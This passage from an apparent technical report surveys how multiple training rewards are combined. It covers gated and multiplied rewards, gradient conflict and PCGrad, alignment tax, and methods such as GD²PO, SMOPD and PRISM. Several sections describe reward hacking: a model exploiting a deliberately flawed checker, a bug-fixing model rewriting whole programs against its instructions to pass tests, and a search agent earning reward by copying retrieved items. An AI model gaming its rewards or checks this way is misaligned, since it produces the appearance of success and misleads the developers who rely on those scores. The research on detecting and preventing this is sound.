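| Small edit, right | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.44 |

The sum gives a wrong fix more than half the reward of a correct rewrite, and when every fix in a group fails, it reinforces whichever looks most human. The product prevents this but penalizes a correct rewrite almost as heavily as a failure. In a group of these three fixes, the rewrite's advantage is −0.13 under the product and +0.23 under Verma's gate. The gate is the better choice for a developer who would rather have a clumsy fix than none.

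Damani and colleagues tested the product on Python bugs, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 22,000 training examples and 500 test examples. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits were about as small as the human ones. A model trained only to pass the tests was also accurate, but it rewrote programs from scratch, against the prompt's instructions. A model trained only to satisfy the discriminator made small edits but didn't become more accurate. A summed reward could have the same result if the discriminator's term dominated.

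Their most interesting result comes from a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker. The model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the flaw. Training on the product raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with little exploitation. A response that tricks the checker probably doesn't look like anything a person would write, so $D$ is low, which makes the product low. Verma's gate would give the same response the full point for correctness.

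### When the main reward is the one at fault

That difference could matter for a search agent too. If the main reward only checks whether retrieved items appear in the answer, the agent can earn it by making one query and copying an item. Verma's agent made roughly one query per question, so it had drifted towards something similar, but for a different reason. Its correctness measure was reasonable, but the other rewards outweighed it.

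Gating wouldn't prevent this shortcut, because copying an item already satisfies the main reward and opens the gate. The gated search cost could even widen the shortcut's lead. With the grounding reward and search cost from the earlier example, one query and a copied item would earn 1.29, while an honest search with three queries would earn 1.07.

Multiplying the reward by a discriminator's score might catch the shortcut, but only if the discriminator can see the queries, because a copied item can look exactly like a human answer. In the bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator saw the problem, the buggy program and the proposed fix, but not the reasoning that led to the fix. The more direct repair is to change the main reward so that it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer instead of with the text the agent has just retrieved.

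## When improving one objective damages another

Gates and products change the score that a response earns, but the training algorithm still has to use those scores to update the model's parameters. An update that makes the model safer can make it worse at writing code, even if every grader is accurate.

An objective's *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves that objective fastest. When developers add several rewards, the algorithm in effect adds their gradients and takes a small step in the combined direction. Two objectives have a *gradient conflict* when a small step along one gradient makes the other objective worse. Researchers usually measure this with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they conflict.

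*Negative transfer* occurs when training on one objective leaves the model worse at another by the end of a run than it would otherwise have been. When safety training lowers a model's general ability, researchers call the loss an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score afterwards. A run can contain many steps where the objectives conflict and still end without lasting damage, so conflict and negative transfer need to be measured separately.

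### Two gradients that disagree

Suppose a model has two parameters and two objectives to maximize, with gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2.4, 1.8)$. The second gradient is three times as long as the first, and the cosine between them is −0.8. A small step changes each objective by approximately the dot product of the step and that objective's gradient. The sum of the two gradients is (−1.4, 1.8), so a step along it changes objective 1 by −1.4 and objective 2 by +6.6 per unit of step size, making objective 1 worse.

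In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy called PCGrad, or *gradient projection*. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$$

Here $g_1 \cdot g_2 = -2.4$ and $\|g_2\|^2 = 9$, so $g_1'$ is (0.36, 0.48). The same operation turns $g_2$ into (0, 1.8). A small step along their sum, (0.36, 2.28), improves both objectives.

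| Update | Step | Effect on objective 1 | Effect on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1.4, 1.8) | −1.4 | +6.6 |
| Project both gradients | (0.36, 2.28) | +0.36 | +3.24 |
| Project only $g_2$ | (1, 1.8) | +1 | +0.84 |
| Project only $g_1$ | (−2.04, 2.28) | −2.04 | +9 |
| Weighted sum, objective 1 counted three times | (0.6, 1.8) | +0.6 | +1.8 |

The last row shows that a weighted sum can also improve both objectives, as it does with any weight between 2.4 and 3.75 on objective 1. The projected update is itself a weighted sum, with weights of 3.4 and 1.27, but projection has the advantage of finding suitable weights again at every step. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed weights may miss directions that would improve every objective. Its method adjusts the direction of each update and trains directly on preference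 pairs. The paper reports better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety, with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

Projecting only one gradient protects the objective whose gradient stays unchanged. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which fine-tunes models on a user's task while trying to keep them safe, picks the gradient to correct at random so that neither objective is systematically favoured. This random choice doesn't protect an objective whose gradient is much shorter than the other's. If the step adds the corrected gradient to the untouched one, the two one-sided rows in the table average −0.52 for objective 1. *GTA* (2025), a method that mixes supervised and reinforcement learning for text classification, keeps only the reinforcement learning gradient when the two conflict.

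### When projection fails

Projection guarantees an improvement only for a small enough step. Suppose objective 1 is $x - y^2/2$, where the parameters $x$ and $y$ both start at zero. Its gradient there is (1, 0), as before. Taking a tenth of the projected step raises the objective by 0.01, but taking a fifth lowers it by 0.03, because the loss from moving $y$ grows faster than the gain from moving $x$.

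Projection also requires that the gradients not point in exactly opposite directions. When it corrects both gradients, each objective keeps a share of the gain it would get from following its own gradient alone. That share is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 36% at a cosine of −0.8 and 2% at −0.99. At −1 the update is zero, since no direction improves both objectives.

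The optimiser can also undo the correction. Most training software blends each gradient with those from earlier steps, so the resulting update can conflict with an objective even if the projected gradient doesn't. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) models the lag this causes as noise. Under its simplifying assumptions, updates that harm no objective become rare when the lag is large, the conflict is severe, there are many objectives or the model has few parameters. The last condition may matter for developers who fine-tune only a small set of added parameters to save memory.

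### The same gradients with and without a solution

A gradient describes the model's present position and says nothing about whether the two goals are compatible. The pair of gradients in the example could come from either of these situations, with both parameters starting at zero and each loss equal to half the squared distance from its target:

- Objective 1 reaches its target anywhere on the line $x = 1$, and objective 2 anywhere on the line $-0.8x + 0.6y = 3$. The lines cross at (1, 6.33), which satisfies both. Even the plain sum gets there with small steps, although $x$ first falls to about −0.47.
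- Objective 1 reaches its target only at the point (1, 0), and objective 2 only at (−2.4, 1.8). The points are 3.85 apart, so nothing satisfies both. The plain sum settles halfway, leaving objective 1 almost twice as far from its target as when it started. Projection prevents that, but objective 2, which starts 3 away from its target, can then get no closer than 2.85.

If some setting of the parameters meets every objective, a better optimiser reaches it sooner. Otherwise, it can only change which objective gets worse. *Dual Optimal* (2026), which trains a model to have a particular persona, treats conflict as a condition at one point in training and separately assumes that some setting of the parameters meets every requirement.

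The temporary dip in the first situation is more dangerous for a language model than for two numbers, because a skill that disappears from the model's responses during the dip may never return. The mathematics model, for example, kept guessing after its brevity reward was removed.

### Measuring the angle during fine-tuning

Researchers measure a conflict by comparing the two objectives' gradients at the same point in training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) does this while training a model on one preference after another. At a training step, its code saves the current gradient, computes the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch of examples, and takes the cosine between the two. It then restores the saved gradient so that the measurement doesn't affect training.

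*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked this cosine step by step in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comparing the safety gradient with gradients from harmful, mathematical and coding data. The cosine oscillated around zero and was often negative. The paper concludes that learning a new task often pulls the model away from the few directions in which its safety gradients are concentrated. It also reports that fixed weights did not resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness, and that safety declined as fine-tuning continued.

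The conflict is steadier when the new data are harmful. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), a quarter of the user's training examples were harmful, and the cosine between the task and safety gradients stayed negative throughout. Projecting only the task gradient brought the cosine to exactly zero. The model's harmfulness score then stayed stable, while it worsened steadily under the comparison methods. According to the paper, the model still learned the harmless part of the task. The gradients conflicted partly because the harmful examples taught what safety training forbids, so in this case projection worked as a filter on bad data.

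Conflict doesn't seem to be spread evenly through a network. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures it separately for each attention head, a small unit that moves information between words, and argues for adjusting only the heads where it is a problem. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that conflict in a model trained by reinforcement learning on several subjects was concentrated in certain modules, most clearly between mathematics and question answering. But even there the gradients were nearly at right angles, so the paper treats the location only as a hint.

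Small cosines are hard to interpret. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found cosines of about 0.006 across all parameters even where a significant relationship existed. It therefore looked only at the 1,000 parameters in one part of the network that safety training had changed most. That raised the typical cosine from 0.029 to 0.119 but didn't strengthen the correlation the measure was meant to reveal.

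A small conflict, even a real one, does little damage in one step unless the gradients differ greatly in length. The plain sum of the gradients makes objective 1 worse only if the second gradient is longer than the first by a factor greater than 1 divided by the absolute value of the cosine. At a cosine of −0.8 that factor is 1.25, but at −0.06 it is about 17. Joarder and colleagues' certainty reward did dominate to that degree, but normalising the rewards fixed the problem without any projection.

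The networks that score two objectives can also create a conflict between them. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trained a video generator with a loss for realism and a reward for human preference. The goals stayed the same, but the cosine between their gradients averaged −0.14 or −0.06 when separate networks scored them and +0.41 when one shared network scored both. Some of that agreement may come from the shared network making the same mistakes on both.

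*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) is the most direct test of whether these measurements predict damage, and it found little evidence that they do. It compared training methods for models that both interpret and generate images. The three configurations with the best trade-offs all used methods that correct conflicting gradients, two of them PCGrad. But no measure of the direction of conflict tracked the differences between methods, and the strongest weighted measure had a correlation of −0.29 with the outcome, just short of the paper's threshold of 0.3. Correcting gradients may therefore help for some reason other than removing conflict, perhaps because it also changes how strongly each objective counts.

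### One reward lowers another

Negative transfer is easiest to see when researchers train on one reward and keep measuring the other. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with image generators in *Arena-T2I Hard*. One kind of reward came from models trained on human preferences between images, which largely reflect how attractive an image is. The other was a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the image follows the prompt. If the prompt asks for a dog with a red collar and the image has no dog, the question about the collar automatically gets a no.

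Training the generator SD3.5-Medium for 1,000 steps on a preference reward called HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its checklist score by about 14%. Training on the checklist instead raised the checklist score by 8% but didn't raise either preference score.

With another generator, FLUX.1-dev, they compared separate and combined training:

| Training reward | Change in checklist score | Change in preference score (PickScore) |
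|---|---|---|
| Preference only | −1.1% | Not applicable |
| Checklist only | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| Both, each normalised first | +10.5% | +3.5% |

The "not applicable" cell marks the reward that the run optimised. Each reward damaged the other when used alone, but the combined run improved both, and it followed prompts better than the run trained only on the checklist. Images can evidently be both attractive and accurate, at least at this level of quality. The single-reward runs did damage because nothing in training opposed a drift away from the omitted goal. The combined run used a weaker preference reward than the one that did the most harm to SD3.5-Medium, so the table doesn't show whether combining rewards would have repaired that greater harm.

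### Dropping the responses that rewards disagree about

In reinforcement learning, rewards can also conflict within a single response. Each reward's gradient for that response is the same vector multiplied by that reward's advantage. If the advantage is +1 for correctness and −1 for brevity, the two gradients are exact opposites, and projecting out the conflicting components would leave nothing.

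Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, published in June, propose dropping such rollouts. The team, at Alibaba, starts from NVIDIA's GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group. A hard rule then discards any rollout that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. A softer rule calculates how much of the signal survives the addition:

$$\text{SNR}_n = \frac{\left|\sum_i w_i A_n^i\right|}{\sum_i \left|w_i A_n^i\right|}$$

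where $A_n^i$ is rollout $n$'s normalised advantage on reward $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight. The ratio is 1 when all the rewards agree and 0 when they cancel, and the method keeps a rollout only if the ratio exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It also shrinks the update for each prompt in proportion to the share of rollouts it has dropped.

The four invented mathematics responses from the beginning of the report show what these rules do:

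| Response | Correct | Format | Length | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, untidy, too long | +1.50 | −0.87 | −0.50 | +0.13 | 0.05 |
| Wrong, tidy, too long | −0.50 | +0.87 | −0.50 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Wrong, tidy, short | −0.50 | +0.87 | +1.50 | +1.87 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, untidy, too long | −0.50 | −0.87 | −0.50 | −1.87 | 1.00 |

The hard rule keeps only the last response, which every reward penalizes. This stops training from reinforcing the short wrong answer, but it also discards the only right one. With a threshold of 0.5, the soft rule drops the right answer and keeps the short wrong one. Both rules measure agreement between rewards without considering which reward matters most, so they can't replace a gate on correctness.

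The published gains over GDPO are mostly small. The tool-calling rows give the share of correct calls, averaged over five runs, and the others give the average of a helpfulness and a harmlessness score:

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | Hard rule | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, two rewards, Qwen 3B | 61.2% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 62.4% |
| Tool calls, three rewards, Qwen 3B | 60.4% | 60.5% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
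| Tool calls, three rewards, Llama 8B | 56.9% | 60.7% | 61.4% | 62.8% |
| Helpful and harmless, Llama 3B | 5.756 | 5.760 | 5.808 | 5.779 |
| Helpful and harmless, Qwen 7B | 5.425 | 5.600 | 5.703 | 5.667 |

The tool-calling gains are no larger than the usual spread between repeated runs. The helpfulness and harmlessness results look better, because both scores rose on all three sets of test prompts on the Qwen model. Conflicts between those two rewards also persisted throughout training, while conflicts between rewards in tool calling often faded early.

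One of the paper's checks suggests that conflicting rollouts do limited harm. The researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter model on only the half of the rollouts with the highest ratios, and another on only the half with the lowest, which were the most conflicted. The first model reached 61.8% tool-calling accuracy, and GDPO with all the rollouts reached 61.6%. The second reached 60.7%, less than a point below GDPO. The filter's advantage also shrank with more responses per prompt. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the hard rule beat GDPO by 0.103 with four rollouts per prompt and by 0.024 with eight.

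In tool calling, the soft rule beat GDPO at every threshold Liu and colleagues tried, with 0.5 the best, and they describe the method as robust to this choice. On helpfulness and harmlessness, however, the average score rose from 5.585 at $\tau = 0.2$ to 5.667 at 0.8. That difference is larger than the soft rule's whole gain over GDPO, and at 0.2 there was no gain. (The paper labels this test as using a 3-billion-parameter model, but the scores at 0.8 are identical to the 7-billion-parameter model's, so the comparison with GDPO assumes the larger one.) With two equally weighted rewards, a threshold of 0.8 keeps a disputed rollout only if one advantage is more than nine times the other, so the soft rule is almost the same as the hard rule.

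Some disagreement between rewards is useful. When Joarder and colleagues trained their mathematics model only on agreement between its answers, its responses grew longer and more random, whereas training it only on certainty had produced short boilerplate. Each reward therefore limited the drift that the other caused, and a filter that removes every disputed response could weaken that effect.

### Training specialists and merging them

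Another approach is to train a separate policy for each reward and then combine the policies. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, August 2026) calls these policies teachers and trains them with GDPO. With two rewards, each teacher puts a weight of, for example, 0.9 on its own reward and 0.1 on the other. A new student model then writes its own responses, and both teachers compute next-token probabilities at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the average of the teachers' probabilities, while a balanced GDPO reward still scores the student's complete responses.

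The reward is necessary because a student trained by imitation alone stops improving once it matches the average of its teachers. On helpfulness and harmlessness, a 7-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 5.544, slightly above its teachers' 5.500 and 5.522. With the reward, it scored 5.639.

SMOPD's largest improvement has little to do with conflict between rewards. With rewards for accuracy and format in tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO produced the right format on only 8.8% of 80 test prompts, and SMOPD raised this to 97.5%. But the format teacher also reached 97.5%, with slightly higher accuracy than the student, so a weight of 0.9 on format would have been enough. Wang and colleagues attribute GDPO's failure to a sparse signal, since most groups contained no correctly formatted response to reinforce. On the 3-billion-parameter model, every method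 reached 97.5% on format, and plain GRPO had the best combined score.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, published in July, keep the specialists separate even after training. Their system, PRISM, trains a "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy for responses that fail on any of them. It then combines their raw scores for each possible next token:

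$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}$$

A developer can change the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ without retraining. With $\gamma = 0.05$, raising any one reward's weight to 0.55 and holding the other two at 0.25 gave the best result on that reward.

The policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix, which avoids storing several models. Every positive policy updates the shared parameters, so their gradients can still conflict there. In a test, using one positive policy for all the rewards lowered correct formatting in tool calling from 95.2% to 94.0% and accuracy from 36.2% to 34.4%, so the separate prefixes help modestly.

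PRISM's lead was largest where the starting model was weakest. On science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 62.7 across format, accuracy and both together with PRISM, against 45.0 with GDPO, mostly because it learned the format. For a Qwen model of the same size, the paper reports a lead of 8 points, but one of its averages doesn't match the scores beside it, and recalculating from those scores gives a lead of about 2.6. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM's lead over the best rival is 0.6. In tool calling, adding format and length rewards hardly changed PRISM's accuracy but clearly lowered GDPO's. Simply summing the rewards also preserved accuracy, but the model learned the added rewards less well.

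SMOPD needs three training runs for two rewards, and the last run also needs memory for both teachers, but the finished student takes no more computation to use than any other model of its size. PRISM needs one run, but its memory use and computation grow with the number of rewards plus one, both in training and when generating answers. Liang and colleagues say that each token takes no longer to produce because PRISM processes the copies in parallel. GD²PO adds almost no computation.

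### How much better training can recover

If a new method improves both goals at once, the earlier method's loss on those goals was avoidable. SMOPD's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model offers a fairly good test, because Wang and colleagues report helpfulness and harmlessness separately on three sets of prompts:

| Test prompts | Helpful, GRPO | Helpful, SMOPD | Harmless, GRPO | Harmless, SMOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
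| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 4.98 | 5.42 | 5.65 | 6.04 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 data) | 4.24 | 4.48 | 5.47 | 5.66 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (mostly about harm) | 5.39 | 5.45 | 6.83 | 6.84 |

On ordinary instructions, SMOPD improved both scores substantially, so plain GRPO had sacrificed more quality than the conflict between the goals required. Averaged over the three sets, the student was almost as helpful as the helpfulness teacher and as harmless as the harmlessness teacher. On the prompts about harm, SMOPD gained almost nothing over GRPO. The two goals may be incompatible there, but there are other possible reasons. All the training prompts were ordinary instructions, and because the reward models were trained on the PKU data, GRPO may already have been close to their maximum scores.

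The size of the gain also depends on how long GDPO trains. Wang and colleagues trained this model for 66 steps, and GDPO scored 5.498 against SMOPD's 5.646. In the GD²PO paper, GDPO scored 5.600 after 100 steps, apparently on the same tests, since the two papers' GRPO scores are identical. More training alone may therefore close about two-thirds of the gap. The reward models used in training also produced the test scores, and neither paper's scores show whether people would prefer the answers.

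No reply can both give a burglar the help he asked for and withhold it, so better optimisation can't remove the conflict. Developers can reduce it only by changing what they count as helpful, as OpenAI did when it gave credit for a well-explained refusal with a safe alternative. A policy can then score well on both rewards, though the burglar still doesn't get the help he asked for.
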